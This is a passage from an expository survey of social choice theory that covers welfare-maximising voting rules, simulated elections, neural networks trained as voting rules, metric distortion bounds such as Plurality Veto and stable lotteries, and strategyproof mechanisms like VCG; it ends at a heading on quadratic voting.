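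If voters are independent, a designer who knows about the parties can correct for this by assigning each alternative its expected utility given the voter's whole ranking. If voters also share information or moods, one ballot helps to interpret another. For example, if almost everyone ranks C last, C may be a disaster for the whole group, whereas a few scattered last places may reflect only mild dislike. The best rule then has to estimate utilities from all the ballots together, and it need not be a scoring rule.

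Correlation between rankings alone is less of a problem. Pivato's model starts from any set of rankings, however similar, and then draws utilities at random to fit them. The scoring rule with the right points still comes arbitrarily close to the greatest welfare as the electorate grows. Voters can differ in how much they care overall, because these differences average out. But the result requires that people with one ranking don't systematically care more than people with another, as they do in the five-voter example.

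Pivato applies the same reasoning to three other rules:

- **Relative utilitarianism**, which adds up utilities on a 0–1 scale, comes close to the greatest welfare if each person's true strength of preference is an independent random factor.
- **Approval voting**, in which each voter approves any number of alternatives, does so if the utilities of approved alternatives all come from one distribution and those of the rest from another. This allows some voters to approve 10% of the alternatives and others 60%, which a scoring rule can't represent.
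- **Rules that elect the Condorcet winner** maximise welfare if the average and the median agree for every pair of alternatives, as majority rule does when they agree for a single pair.

Pivato shows that the condition on averages and medians is very likely to hold in a large electorate whose utilities are drawn independently from, for example, a multivariate normal distribution in which every alternative has a different mean. With seven alternatives, 10,000 voters and illustrative values for the constants in the proof, the condition holds with probability at least 97.5%. It can fail, as in the eleven-voter example, where A is the Condorcet winner, so the median voter prefers it to B, but B has the higher expected average utility when utilities are uniform.

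Noise in the utilities can average out too. Suppose a planner has an estimate of each person's utilities, with random errors, and doesn't know exactly how to compare one person's scale with another's. In one of Pivato's examples, 600,000 people are enough for a 99% chance that the alternative with the highest estimated total has an average utility within 1.1% of the best, measured as a share of the utility range. The errors must be independent and average to zero for each person. If everyone overestimates how much they will enjoy something, adding more people doesn't correct the error.

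### Simulated elections

Pivato observes that when utilities are independent and neutral, all alternatives have roughly the same average utility in a large electorate, so it hardly matters which one wins. With 100 voters, ten alternatives and uniform utilities, an alternative picked at random has, on average, about 92% of the welfare of the best one.

Weber's measure of a voting rule allows for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over a random pick the rule achieves:

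efficiency = (average welfare of the winner − average welfare of a random pick) / (average welfare of the best alternative − average welfare of a random pick)

For uniform utilities and a very large electorate, the efficiency of a scoring rule is the correlation between the points a voter gives each candidate and how far the voter's utility for that candidate is above or below the voter's average. With m candidates, the efficiency is √(m/(m + 1)) for the Borda count and √(3m)/(m + 1) for plurality.

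| Efficiency | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 82% | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| Plurality | 82% | 75% | 65% | 50% |

With two alternatives, both rules are the same as majority rule, and no rule based on rankings has a higher average. The missing 18% is lost because the rankings don't show how strongly people feel. A longer ranking gives more information about this, since an alternative ten places below another is probably much worse. The Borda count uses that information, while plurality discards it.

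Most simulations use less artificial electorates. In the 1980s, Samuel Merrill simulated elections with 25 to 201 voters and 2 to 10 candidates. Some of these used *spatial* models, in which voters and candidates have positions on political issues and voters prefer candidates close to them. Plurality had the lowest efficiency. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, did somewhat better, and approval voting better still. The Borda count had the highest efficiency, just ahead of a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Merrill's percentages are not comparable with Weber's because he first put each voter's utilities on a common scale, which makes majority rule 100% efficient with two candidates. Robert Bordley's simulations from the same period also found plurality worse than other rules.

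Later studies varied the electorates more. In 2017 Jameson Quinn used a model in which voters form clusters and smaller clusters within them. In some scenarios the best rule was ranked pairs, which elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, and in others it was a method that asks voters for marks instead of rankings. In 2025 Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit compared 36 voting methods in a spatial model with 15 parameters. The Borda count and methods that elect Condorcet winners gave the highest welfare, and plurality and instant-runoff voting did significantly worse.

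The case against plurality is strong because it does badly in very different models. The simulations are less helpful for choosing between the Borda count and Condorcet methods, because which does better depends on how the simulated voters' utilities are generated. A designer with data on the actual population doesn't have to guess how utilities are distributed.

### Learning the points from sampled utilities

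Boutilier and colleagues expected their third model to have the greatest practical impact. In this model, the designer has a sample of past or simulated electorates with known utilities, works out the rankings each electorate would have submitted, and looks for the rule with the highest average welfare on the sample. The model does not assume independence or neutrality.

They limit the search to scoring rules. An arbitrary rule might do better, but explaining it to voters could require listing the winner for every possible set of ballots.

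The size of the sample matters because a rule may fit the sampled electorates well by chance. They first consider *k-approval*, which gives one point to each of a voter's top k alternatives. The designer chooses only k, so there are just m − 1 rules to compare. To come within ε of the best one with probability 1 − δ, a sample of order

log(m/δ)/ε²

is enough, and in all but small electorates no method can manage with a smaller order. For general scoring rules, a sample of order

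(m log m + log(1/δ))/ε²

is enough, and at least order (m + log(1/δ))/ε² is necessary. Halving the permitted error ε quadruples the sample in both cases. Going from 10 to 100 alternatives at δ = 5% increases the first expression by less than half, but the second almost twentyfold.

Neither bound depends on the number of voters, even though a larger electorate can produce far more combinations of ballots. This is because a scoring rule's winner depends only on which alternative in each pair gets more points. In a given electorate, each such comparison divides the space of possible point values into two parts. With d sampled electorates, the comparisons together divide it into at most (2edm)ᵐ regions, where e is about 2.718. All rules in a region elect the same winners throughout the sample, so relatively few rules can be distinguished using the sample, and there are few opportunities for a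 bad one to look good by chance.

Boutilier and colleagues prove that finding the best points for a sample is APX-hard, which means that, unless P = NP, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best result on every sample. But the ratio in their proof is only about 1.0017, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast method that always comes within 0.2% of the best.

They solve the problem with an integer program like the one described in the previous section. Its main unknowns are the points for each place, which must add up to 1 and never increase down the ranking. For every sampled electorate and every pair of alternatives, another unknown equals 1 if the first alternative scores at least as high as the second and 0 otherwise. These 0–1 values determine the winners, and the program maximises the winners' total welfare, averaging over ties. With 8 alternatives and 100 sampled electorates,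 the program has about 25,800 constraints and 13,700 unknowns in addition to the points.

They tested the method on the joke ratings mentioned in the previous section. The alternatives were the eight jokes with the most ratings, and the voters were the 50,699 people who had rated all eight. The training sample consisted of 100 electorates of 100 people each. Computing the points took 23.6 hours, and the result was certain to be within about 1.5% of the best for that sample:

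0.25, 0.15, 0.14, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10, 0

The learned rule separates first and last place from the six places between them, which get very similar scores. The Borda count has equal gaps between all places. When Boutilier and colleagues tested both rules on 406 new electorates of 100 people, the learned rule did slightly worse than Borda. They attribute this to overfitting, since the theory calls for learning from many more than 100 electorates.

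The differences were tiny. The learned rule, the Borda count and the harmonic rule all had an average loss factor below 1.009, and the worst loss factor was roughly 1.1. The 3-approval rule had an average of 1.0113 and a worst case of about 1.15. In a separate test with uniform random utilities, the Borda count's average was well below 1.01 for every number of voters and alternatives tried, and its loss factor did not exceed 1.1 in any of the 1,000 electorates generated for each setting.

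These numbers may overstate how well the rules do. The original joke ratings ran from −10 to 10, and the researchers added 10 to each to avoid negative utilities. Adding the same amount to every alternative's welfare moves all the ratios closer to 1. Even a random pick does well in the uniform test when the electorate is large. Still, the experiments show that quite different points can lead to nearly the same welfare, at least for jokes. A group with a modest amount of data may do just as well with a standard rule.

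### Neural networks as voting rules

A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the function gives the desired outputs. Early work used neural networks and other machine-learning methods to imitate existing voting rules. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2024) cites a study in which such methods predicted winners with up to 99% accuracy under the Borda rule, but at most 85% under the Kemeny rule.

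Anil and Bao (2021), in *Learning to Elect*, went further and trained networks to maximise welfare. They used three designs that treat the ballots as a set, so swapping two voters can't change the outcome and the same network can handle any number of voters. The simplest design processes each ballot separately, combines the results, and passes them to a second network that picks the winner. The other two let the network compare ballots before combining them. Each network had about 10 million parameters.

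The networks trained on simulated elections with 2 to 99 voters and 2 to 29 alternatives. For each election, a program with access to the voters' utilities picked the alternative with the greatest welfare, and the networks learned to predict that choice from the rankings alone. Training took 320,000 steps of 64 elections each. The networks were then tested on three kinds of electorate. Each voter's utilities always added up to 1. In "uniform" electorates, every way of dividing this total among the alternatives was equally likely. In "polarised" electorates, most voters strongly preferred one alternative, and in "indecisive" ones, most had no strong preference.

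| How often the rule picks the best alternative | Uniform | Polarised | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 67–69% | 66–68% | 68–70% |
| Best scoring rule for the distribution | 65% | 65% | 67% |
| Borda count | 56% | 50% | 61% |
| Copeland's rule | 52% | 48% | 56% |
| Plurality | 42% | 47% | 39% |

The networks picked the best alternative clearly more often than the standard rules did, and they also produced more welfare. They picked it slightly more often than the best scoring rule too, but without producing more welfare on average, since no rule based on rankings can beat that rule's average. The networks were trained to pick the best alternative as often as possible, and training penalised a nearly perfect second-best choice as much as a terrible one. The best scoring rule maximises average welfare, so it will miss the best alternative slightly more often if that makes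 its mistakes less harmful.

The Borda count does worse in the uniform electorates because it uses the wrong points. When utilities add up to 1, the right points are those of the exponential rule. With ten alternatives and last place worth nothing, that rule makes second place worth 65% as much as first, while the Borda count makes it worth 89%. So if the goal is total utility and the distribution is known and neutral, one number for each position can replace the 10 million numbers. Networks are more useful for other goals, such as a measure of welfare that takes inequality into account, for which nobody had worked out the best rule. When Anil and Bao trained networks on that measure, the networks picked the best alternative in the uniform electorates 65–66% of the time, compared with 58% for the Borda count.

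Anil and Bao also tested how well networks that imitate existing rules perform in unfamiliar elections. Networks trained to imitate the Borda count on at most 99 voters still picked its winner 95–99% of the time with 150 to 199 voters. On real rankings of sushi, films and puzzles, networks trained on simulated ballots agreed with the rules they imitated at least 96% of the time. These tests measured imitation, not welfare. If second choices become more valuable, a network trained to maximise welfare for one distribution of utilities cannot detect the change from the rankings alone. Anil and Bao caution against relying on such networks before somebody has examined their worst cases.

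*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews the work that followed. DeepVoting, a system that Matone and colleagues introduced in 2024, first summarises the ballots in forms that voting theorists already use, such as how many voters rank each alternative in each position. This allows smaller networks to handle larger electorates. The system outputs a set of probabilities, so small changes to the network change the outcome gradually. The researchers could therefore train a network to imitate a familiar rule and then adjust it to reduce a particular fault, such as the *no-show paradox*, in which a voter gets a better result by not voting.

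An and Du also report that ordinary networks often behave like the Borda count even when trained to imitate something else, and that developers can produce the same rule unintentionally when they train language models on human comparisons.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that networks trained to imitate a voting rule often violated the axioms behind it even when they predicted its winners well, especially on kinds of elections that were not in their training data. A utilitarian may accept these violations if average welfare is high, but an average over familiar elections gives little assurance about an unusual one. Nobody can work out what the network will do there by inspecting its millions of parameters. With a scoring rule, voters can look up the points and recount the result themselves.

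## How much better can rules do when preferences reflect distances or shared attributes?

A designer who has no data on voters' utilities may still know what determines them. When a town chooses a site for a library, for example, most residents want it close to home. They submit only rankings of the sites, but those rankings must be consistent with distances on a map, which rules out many of the utilities behind the worst cases on the unit-sum scale.

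### Costs as distances

In the *metric model*, every voter and every alternative is a point in some space. The distance between a voter and an alternative measures how bad the alternative is for that voter, so voters rank the alternatives from nearest to farthest. The rule must use only these rankings to choose an alternative whose total distance from the voters is low. Distortion is now the worst-case ratio of the expected total distance of the rule's choice to the lowest total distance of any alternative, so 1 is still perfect.

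The space can be geographical, or it can have a dimension for each political issue, as in the spatial models that Merrill simulated. The theory requires only that distances satisfy the *triangle inequality*, meaning that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly.

This inequality makes it unnecessary to put each voter on a common scale. If x and y are a distance D apart, then:

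- No voter's costs for x and y can differ by more than D.
- A voter who prefers x to y has a cost of at least D/2 for y, because the two costs add up to at least D and the cost of y is the larger.

So nobody can care far more than everyone else about the choice between x and y. Measuring in miles instead of kilometres multiplies every total by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

Suppose at least half of the n voters prefer x to y, and let D be the distance between x and y. Each of these voters is at least D/2 from y, so the total cost of y is at least nD/4. The cost of x can exceed the cost of y only for voters who prefer y, by at most D each and nD/2 in total. That is at most twice the total cost of y, so x costs at most three times as much as y. Ghasemi and colleagues use this argument to compare two alternatives, but it also shows that a Condorcet winner never has a distortion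 above 3, however many alternatives there are. By contrast, on the unit-sum scale, a Condorcet winner whom everybody ranked second could have zero total utility.

No deterministic rule can guarantee a total distance less than 3 times the smallest possible. Suppose one voter prefers A, another prefers B, and A and B are 2 km apart. If the rule picks A, the first voter may live halfway between the two and the second right next to B. The voters' total distance is then 1 + 2 = 3 km to A, but only 1 + 0 = 1 km to B. If the rule picks B, the same example with A and B swapped gives the same ratio.

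A coin toss has an expected cost of 2 in both cases, twice the minimum. Any other probabilities do worse in one of the two cases, so no randomised rule can guarantee a distortion below 2.

### How deterministic rules reached 3

*An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (Frank, 2026) traces the search for a rule that matches this limit. Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl introduced the metric model in 2015 with a guarantee of 5. Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang lowered it to 2 + √5 (about 4.24) in 2019, and Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah reached 3 in 2020 with a rule called *Plurality Matching*.

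Plurality Matching looks for an alternative w that allows a special pairing of voters. Every voter i gets a partner j (possibly i), every voter serves as a partner exactly once, and i must like w at least as much as j's favourite, f. For any other alternative x, the triangle inequality then gives

d(i, w) ≤ d(i, f) ≤ d(i, x) + d(x, j) + d(j, f) ≤ d(i, x) + 2d(j, x)

The middle step goes from i to x, then to j, then to j's favourite. The last step holds because j's favourite is at least as close to j as x is. Because each voter appears once as i and once as j, adding up these inequalities shows that w's total distance from the voters is at most three times that of x.

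The hard part was proving that such a w always exists. In 2022, Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe found a much simpler rule that always produces one. Under *Plurality Veto*, each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing one point each from the alternative they like least among those that still have points. There are as many points as voters, so the last voter removes the last point, and the alternative that held it wins.

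Suppose three voters rank P, Q, R, two rank Q, R, P, and two rank R, Q, P:

| Turn | Voter's ranking | Takes a point from | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | P, Q, R | R | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | P, Q, R | R | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | P, Q, R | Q | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Q, R, P | P | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Q, R, P | P | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | R, Q, P | P | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | R, Q, P | Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

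Q wins, and each veto gives one of the pairs of voters used in the proof. When a voter took a point from an alternative, Q still had points, so the voter liked Q at least as much as that alternative. The voter's partner is the one who gave the alternative that point by ranking it first.

Plurality would have elected P. If Q and R are at the same spot, their four supporters live there, and P's three supporters live halfway between that spot and P, one unit from each, then the voters' total distance is 11 units to P and 3 to Q, a ratio of 3.67. With m alternatives, each ranked first by the same number of voters, the same arrangement gives plurality a ratio of 2m − 1.

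The order in which voters veto can decide a close election. If A and B have one supporter each, whoever goes first gets their favourite. Kizilkaya and Kempe removed this dependence in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) by having all voters veto at the same time, each continuously subtracting points from their least-liked surviving alternative. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) shows that Plurality Veto is an instance of the same general rule as the economist Hervé Moulin's "vote by veto" from 1981.

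The guarantee of 3 depends on all the alternatives being available at once. Ghasemi and colleagues consider a committee that interviews job candidates one by one and can't go back to anyone it has passed over. No deterministic rule can then guarantee less than √13 (about 3.61), even with three candidates. The best guarantee they prove for any number of candidates is about 4.24.

### From 3 to 2.5 with lotteries

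Random dictatorship guarantees 3 − 2/n. If voter v's favourite wins, any other voter can reach it by going to the best alternative, then to v, and then to v's favourite. The last two legs together are at most twice v's distance from the best alternative. Averaging over all v gives the bound, which is hardly better than Plurality Veto's for a large electorate.

For years many researchers suspected that the best possible guarantee for a lottery was 2. Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan disproved this in 2022 with an election on which no lottery does better than 2.1126. In 2024 they and two colleagues found the first rule with a guarantee clearly below 3. It guarantees 2.753 by mixing a maximal lottery with a random dictatorship restricted to alternatives that do well enough in pairwise votes.

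Frank lowered this to 2.5 in August 2026 by using a maximal lottery half the time and a new rule, *Integrated Veto*, the other half. Integrated Veto runs the simultaneous version of the veto process, but gives each alternative a probability proportional to its average number of points during the process. In the seven-voter example, it picks P 32% of the time, Q 49% and R 19%. Q is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always picks it, and the mixture picks Q 74% of the time. Qilin Ye found the same mixture independently.

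The two halves have different weaknesses. Frank's proof considers every possible group I of alternatives, which one can think of as those close to the best one. It uses two numbers:

- q is the share of voters who do *not* rank I's strongest member above everything outside I.
- The *loss* is the probability that a random voter prefers all of I to the alternative the lottery picks.

If the loss is at most λq for every group, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ. The loss is at most q² under Integrated Veto and at most the smaller of q and ½ under a maximal lottery. Integrated Veto is good when q is small, because almost everyone then agrees on a strong member of I, while a maximal lottery is good when q is close to 1. The average of the two bounds is at most ¾q, which gives a distortion of at most 1 + 2 × ¾ = 2.5.

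Frank also shows that 2.5 is exact for this rule. Suppose every voter is 1 km from an alternative a, and each small faction has its own favourite, which is also 1 km from the faction but 3 km from everyone else. A slim majority prefers another alternative, b, to a, and b is the Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery picks b, which is about 2 km from voters on average, and Integrated Veto picks one of the factions' favourites, which is nearly 3 km from voters on average.

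### Stable lotteries and the last hundredth

Later rules use variants of the stable lotteries over committees that gave the √m guarantee on the unit-sum scale, rather than mixing two methods. A *stable k-lottery* is the variant with k independent draws from a single lottery. For any fixed alternative, a random voter prefers it to all k draws with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

With k = 1 this is a maximal lottery, and as k grows it approaches random dictatorship. The five voters, three of whom prefer A to B, illustrate the range:

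| Draws | A | B | Worst-case cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (maximal lottery) | 100% | 0% | 2.33 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 2.07 |
| Very many (random dictatorship) | 60% | 40% | 2.20 |

The 80% comes from a property of these lotteries. If a random voter picks their favourite from k + 1 draws, the result has the same probabilities as the lottery itself. With three draws, an A supporter can choose A 99.2% of the time, and a B supporter has only A to choose from 51.2% of the time. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives 80% again.

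Shah (2026), in *Draw, Then Draw*, also makes the number of draws, D, random. Under a *random-size stable lottery*, the probability that a random voter prefers a fixed alternative to all D draws is at most the average of 1/(D + 1). The first version of the paper proved a distortion bound of 2.1441, using proofs that Shah obtained from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model. The revised version restricts D to 1, 2 or 32 and lowers the bound to 2.13609.

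The proof measures how much greater each voter's expected distance from the lottery's choice is than their distance from the best alternative. No good bound on this excess holds for every voter separately, because a voter very close to the best alternative may be far from any other choice. Shah therefore adds a correction to each voter's excess, negative for some voters and positive for others. Stability makes these corrections average to zero, so a bound on the corrected values also bounds the real average.

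The lottery does badly on some elections with few draws and on others with many. With a single draw, it always elects the winner of a 51–49 vote, whose total distance from the voters can be almost three times the loser's. With very many draws, it spreads its probability over favourites that are close to one faction and far from everyone else. Varying the number of draws, D, balances the two problems but can't remove them. Shah proves that for every distribution of D there are elections on which the lottery's expected total distance is at least 2.136 times the minimum, so a different distribution could barely improve the worst-case guarantee.

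*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, by Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), gives an upper bound of 2.1248 in its November 2026 revision. The first version gave 2.13713, which Ghasemi and colleagues cite as the latest upper bound. The paper generalises the stability condition. Let r be the probability that a voter prefers some alternative to a single draw. The voter prefers it to all k draws with probability rᵏ, so Shah's condition limits the average of a mixture of powers of r. Cai and colleagues allow any continuous function of r that never decreases, including functions that no mixture of powers can produce.

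AI models did much of the mathematics here too. GPT-5.6 Sol found the proof for stable k-lotteries, including a distortion of 7/3 for k = 2, and then the first bounds for the general family. The human authors spent several weeks understanding and simplifying the argument. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, found that the best possible bound for the general family is about 2.12466. Closing the remaining gap to 2.1126 will therefore require either another kind of rule or a harder election.

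| Rule | Distortion at most |
|---|---|
| Copeland's rule | 5 |
| Plurality Veto (best possible for a deterministic rule) | 3 |
| Random dictatorship | 3 − 2/n |
| Maximal lottery and restricted random dictatorship, 2024 | 2.753 |
| Maximal lottery and Integrated Veto, August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Random-size stable lottery, September 2026 | 2.1361 |
| Generalised stable lottery, November 2026 | 2.1248 |
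| *No rule can guarantee less than* | 2.1126 |

The last few steps matter more to theorists than to voters. A group choosing a library site won't notice the difference between 2.136 and 2.125, but it can improve its guarantee from 3 to a little over 2 by using a lottery.

### Drawing from a short list

A lottery with finely tuned probabilities over dozens of alternatives is hard to explain. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) studies simpler rules that publish a list of fixed length, possibly with repeated alternatives, and pick each entry with equal probability. It shows that some fixed length is enough to guarantee a distortion below 3, however many voters and alternatives there are.

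They also prove that every alternative a maximal lottery can pick has a total distance from the voters of at most 4 + √17, or about 8.12, times the minimum. Integrated Veto has no such limit. The limit matters to a group that votes only once, because a rule with a low expected total distance can still have a small chance of a very bad outcome.

That difference matters when shortening a lottery to a list. A lottery can give a terrible alternative a probability of one in a million, but any entry on a list of 100 has a probability of at least 1%. In *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting*, Jia and Peng (2026) therefore start from Frank's mixture and first remove the alternatives that lose all their points early in the veto process. Their lists have a distortion below 3 with 164 entries, at most about 2.78 with 802, and at most about 2.61 with 10,000, and the bound approaches 2.5 as the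 list grows. A list of 164 entries is long, and these figures are only what the proofs can guarantee.

No list of K entries can guarantee a distortion below 1 + 4/(K + 1), which is 7/3 for two entries. Cai and colleagues conjecture that two entries are enough to get below 3. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) comes close to proving this by showing that every election has a lottery over two alternatives whose distortion is below 3 by a fixed amount. A computer can find this lottery quickly, but its two probabilities may have to be unequal. The conjecture requires equal probabilities, so it is still open.

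### How much the distance assumption does

On the unit-sum scale, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below order m². When preferences reflect distances, the limit is 3, mainly because the model excludes the hard cases. It assumes that a kilometre matters equally to everyone. A resident who can't drive may care far more about the library's location than a neighbour with a car, but the model can't represent this difference if they live in the same place. The assumption is even stronger for political issues, since people with the same opinions may differ greatly in how much they care about them. Someone who doubts that utilities are comparable between people will have the same doubts about distances in a space of opinions.

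A guarantee about costs also differs from a guarantee about welfare. Suppose each voter's cost is 1 minus their utility. In the five-voter example, A then has a total cost of 3.60 and B has 2.15, a ratio of 1.67, while B's welfare is 2.04 times that of A. B is best on both measures, but the size of the mistake of choosing A depends on the measure. If the best alternative has an average utility of 0.9, tripling the average cost from 0.1 to 0.3 still leaves 78% of the welfare. If the best average is 2/3 or less, an alternative with up to three times the cost may have no welfare at all.

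The metric model is most convincing when the costs are actual travel times or distances. In other settings, a distortion of 3 is good evidence that a rule avoids options far from most voters, but little evidence of how well it serves voters with unusually high stakes.

### Utility as a weighted sum of attributes

*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* uses utilities instead of costs and assumes that they depend on d attributes. A restaurant might score 0.8 for vegetarian food and 0.2 for low prices. A voter who gives the two attributes equal weight has a utility of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 for it. Weights and scores cannot be negative, and each voter's weights add up to 1, as do each alternative's scores. The model also assumes that each voter's weights are a mixture of the scores of the available alternatives, which guarantees that every voter has a utility of at least 1/d for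 some alternative.

If every alternative has just one attribute, which it shares with no other, this is the unit-sum model. The old lower bounds therefore carry over with d in place of m. The gain comes when there are many more alternatives than attributes:

| | Lottery | Deterministic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule knows the attributes | order √d, the best possible | between order d² and order d³ |
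| Rule sees only rankings | at most order d | no bound known that depends only on d |

The rule behind the d³ bound is *max coordinate plurality*. It shortlists the alternative with the highest score for each attribute, then holds a plurality vote among these alternatives, of which there are at most d. Every voter gives some attribute a weight of at least 1/d. Because the voter's weights are a mixture of the alternatives' scores, some alternative scores at least 1/d for that attribute, and so the shortlisted one does too. Each voter therefore values some shortlisted alternative at 1/d² or more. The winner gets at least n/d votes, so its welfare is at least n/d³, and no alternative's welfare can exceed n.

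With ten attributes, this guarantees only 0.1% of the best possible welfare, but it does so whether there are a hundred alternatives or a billion. That matters for language models, the paper's intended application, because a question has too many possible replies to count, and a guarantee that gets worse with every new alternative is useless. Adding a near-copy of an alternative is also harmless in this model, because it doesn't change any voter's utility for the others. The lottery with the √d guarantee adapts the stable lottery rule.

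A weighted sum also can't represent the value of a project that is worth nothing until it has enough money to be completed. Nor can it represent a taste for spicy food only when the food is cheap, unless "cheap and spicy" is a separate attribute. The assumption also requires someone to find the attributes. In the paper's experiments, they come from patterns in users' ratings for recommendation systems, and from a language model's numerical representations of text for opinion surveys. The paper uses these data to compare standard rules with an algorithm that computes the lowest-distortion choice for the given rankings and attributes. If the inferred attributes leave out something voters care about, the computed guarantee no longer applies to their real utilities.

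### Rules for a designer who doesn't know which model is right

A rule that is nearly optimal in one model can fail badly in another. The half-uniform harmonic rule and the stable lottery rule pick a random alternative half the time, which protects welfare on the unit-sum scale. But if everyone lives next to A and another site is 1,000 km away, any fixed chance of picking the distant site can make the expected total distance arbitrarily many times the total distance to A. Plurality, nearly the best deterministic rule on the unit-sum scale, has a metric distortion that grows with the number of alternatives. Plurality Veto does well with distances but can do badly on the unit-sum scale, because its winner may be ranked first by only one voter, who may be indifferent among all m alternatives.

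Gkatzelis and colleagues combine the two in *Pruned Plurality Veto*. The rule first discards every alternative with much less than the average share of first-place votes, then runs Plurality Veto on the rest. It has a metric distortion of at most 9 + ε and a unit-sum distortion of order m²/ε, where ε is any small positive number and sets how strict the pruning is.

The unit-sum guarantee follows as it does for plurality, because the winner has at least a fixed fraction of n/m first places. The factor of 9 is roughly the product of two factors of 3, one from the pruning and one from Plurality Veto. If few voters lose their favourite in the pruning, the favourite of a randomly drawn voter among the rest has, on average, a total distance little more than three times the minimum, so at least one surviving alternative does no worse than that. Plurality Veto then picks a survivor whose total distance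 is at most three times that of the best survivor.

With lotteries, the *Truncated Harmonic* rule keeps the metric distortion below a constant and has a unit-sum distortion of about √m. A designer who can't tell whether preferences reflect distances therefore loses only a constant factor in the metric guarantee, and the unit-sum guarantee worsens hardly any faster as m grows. But the constant factor still matters. If preferences do reflect distances, Plurality Veto guarantees a distortion of at most 3, while the pruned version guarantees only about 9, so anyone with good evidence for the metric model is better off without the pruning.

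## Can total utility be maximised when people may misreport their preferences?

The guarantees so far assume that voters report their preferences honestly. A rule that adds up reported utilities gives them a reason not to. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, use an example with three voters:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
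| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

If everyone is honest, A wins. But if voter 1 reports a utility of 0 for A, A's total falls to 1.6 and B wins. Voter 1 gains 0.3 and the group as a whole loses 0.3.

Exaggeration can spread until the reports contain no information about strength of preference. In the five-voter example, honest reports give B a total of 2.85 and A 1.40. If every voter puts their whole unit of utility on their favourite, A wins by 3 to 2, as it would under plurality.

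A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can gain by misreporting, whatever the other voters report. If the rule uses a lottery, to gain means to get a higher expected utility.

### Charging people for the losses they cause

If people can pay money, the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* (VCG) is a strategyproof way to pick the alternative with the greatest total utility. Everyone reports how much money each alternative is worth to them, and VCG picks the one with the greatest reported total. Each person then pays the amount by which their participation lowers the others' total reported value.

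Suppose Ann values A at 10, while Bob and Carol value B at 6 and 3. A wins by 10 to 9. Without Ann, B would have won and Bob and Carol would have had a total of 9, so Ann pays 9 and gains 1 overall. Bob and Carol pay nothing, because A would have won without either of them. If A were worth only 8 to Ann, she could still get it by claiming 10, but she would then pay 9 for something worth 8 to her.

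The proof that honesty is always best takes a few lines. Let uᵢ be person i's true values, rⱼ the reports of each other person j, and x the chosen alternative. After paying, person i has

uᵢ(x) + Σⱼ rⱼ(x) − maxᵧ Σⱼ rⱼ(y)

where the sums leave out person i. The last term doesn't depend on i's report, so i wants x to maximise uᵢ(x) + Σⱼ rⱼ(x). The mechanism maximises rᵢ(x) + Σⱼ rⱼ(x). If i reports rᵢ = uᵢ, these are the same thing, so no other report can give i a better result.

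The proof assumes that a person's utility is the value of the outcome minus the payment. As Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out, this puts everyone's valuations in dollars, which makes it natural to add them. But the total then measures willingness to pay. If Ann is rich and Bob is poor, $10 may matter less to her than $6 does to him, but the mechanism still picks A.

Another problem is that the payments have to leave the group. In the example, the three people get a total of 10 from A but lose 9 in payment, which leaves them with 1. A majority vote would have picked B and left them with a total of 9. Giving Ann's payment to Bob and Carol would give them a reason to exaggerate, since Bob could increase the amount they share by raising his report from 6 to 6.9.

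Drexl and Kleiner show in *Why Voting?* that this problem is hard to avoid. They consider a committee that accepts or rejects a proposal. Its rule must be deterministic and strategyproof, ignore members' names when making the decision, need no outside money, and give nobody a reason to abstain. A refund to one member can depend only on what the others report. Whatever they report, this member could make a report that leaves nobody decisive, and then nobody pays anything. Any refund would then need outside money, so the rule can give no refunds at all. The group therefore loses every payment that makes the rule respond to strength of preference. Under a regularity condition on how members' values are distributed, these payments cost more than the better decisions are worth, so the best rule is a vote with a suitable majority threshold and no payments.

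Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock argued in 1976 that the lost payments are negligible in large populations. Payment schemes from 1979 balance the budget and still pick the best alternative. Under these schemes, however, honesty is best only on average, and only for people with correct beliefs about the distribution of other people's values. Drexl and Kleiner's case for voting is therefore strongest in small committees whose members know little about each other.

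VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. If Bob and Carol each claim that B is worth 11 to them, B wins by 22 to 10. Neither pays anything, because B would still have won by 11 to 10 if only one of them had reported.

According to Roberts' theorem, which Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen cite, weighted sums of utilities are essentially the only objectives that a strategyproof mechanism can exactly maximise when preferences are unrestricted, even with payments. So a designer who prefers another objective, such as Rawls's maximin, can't simply substitute it for the sum.

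### Quadratic voting

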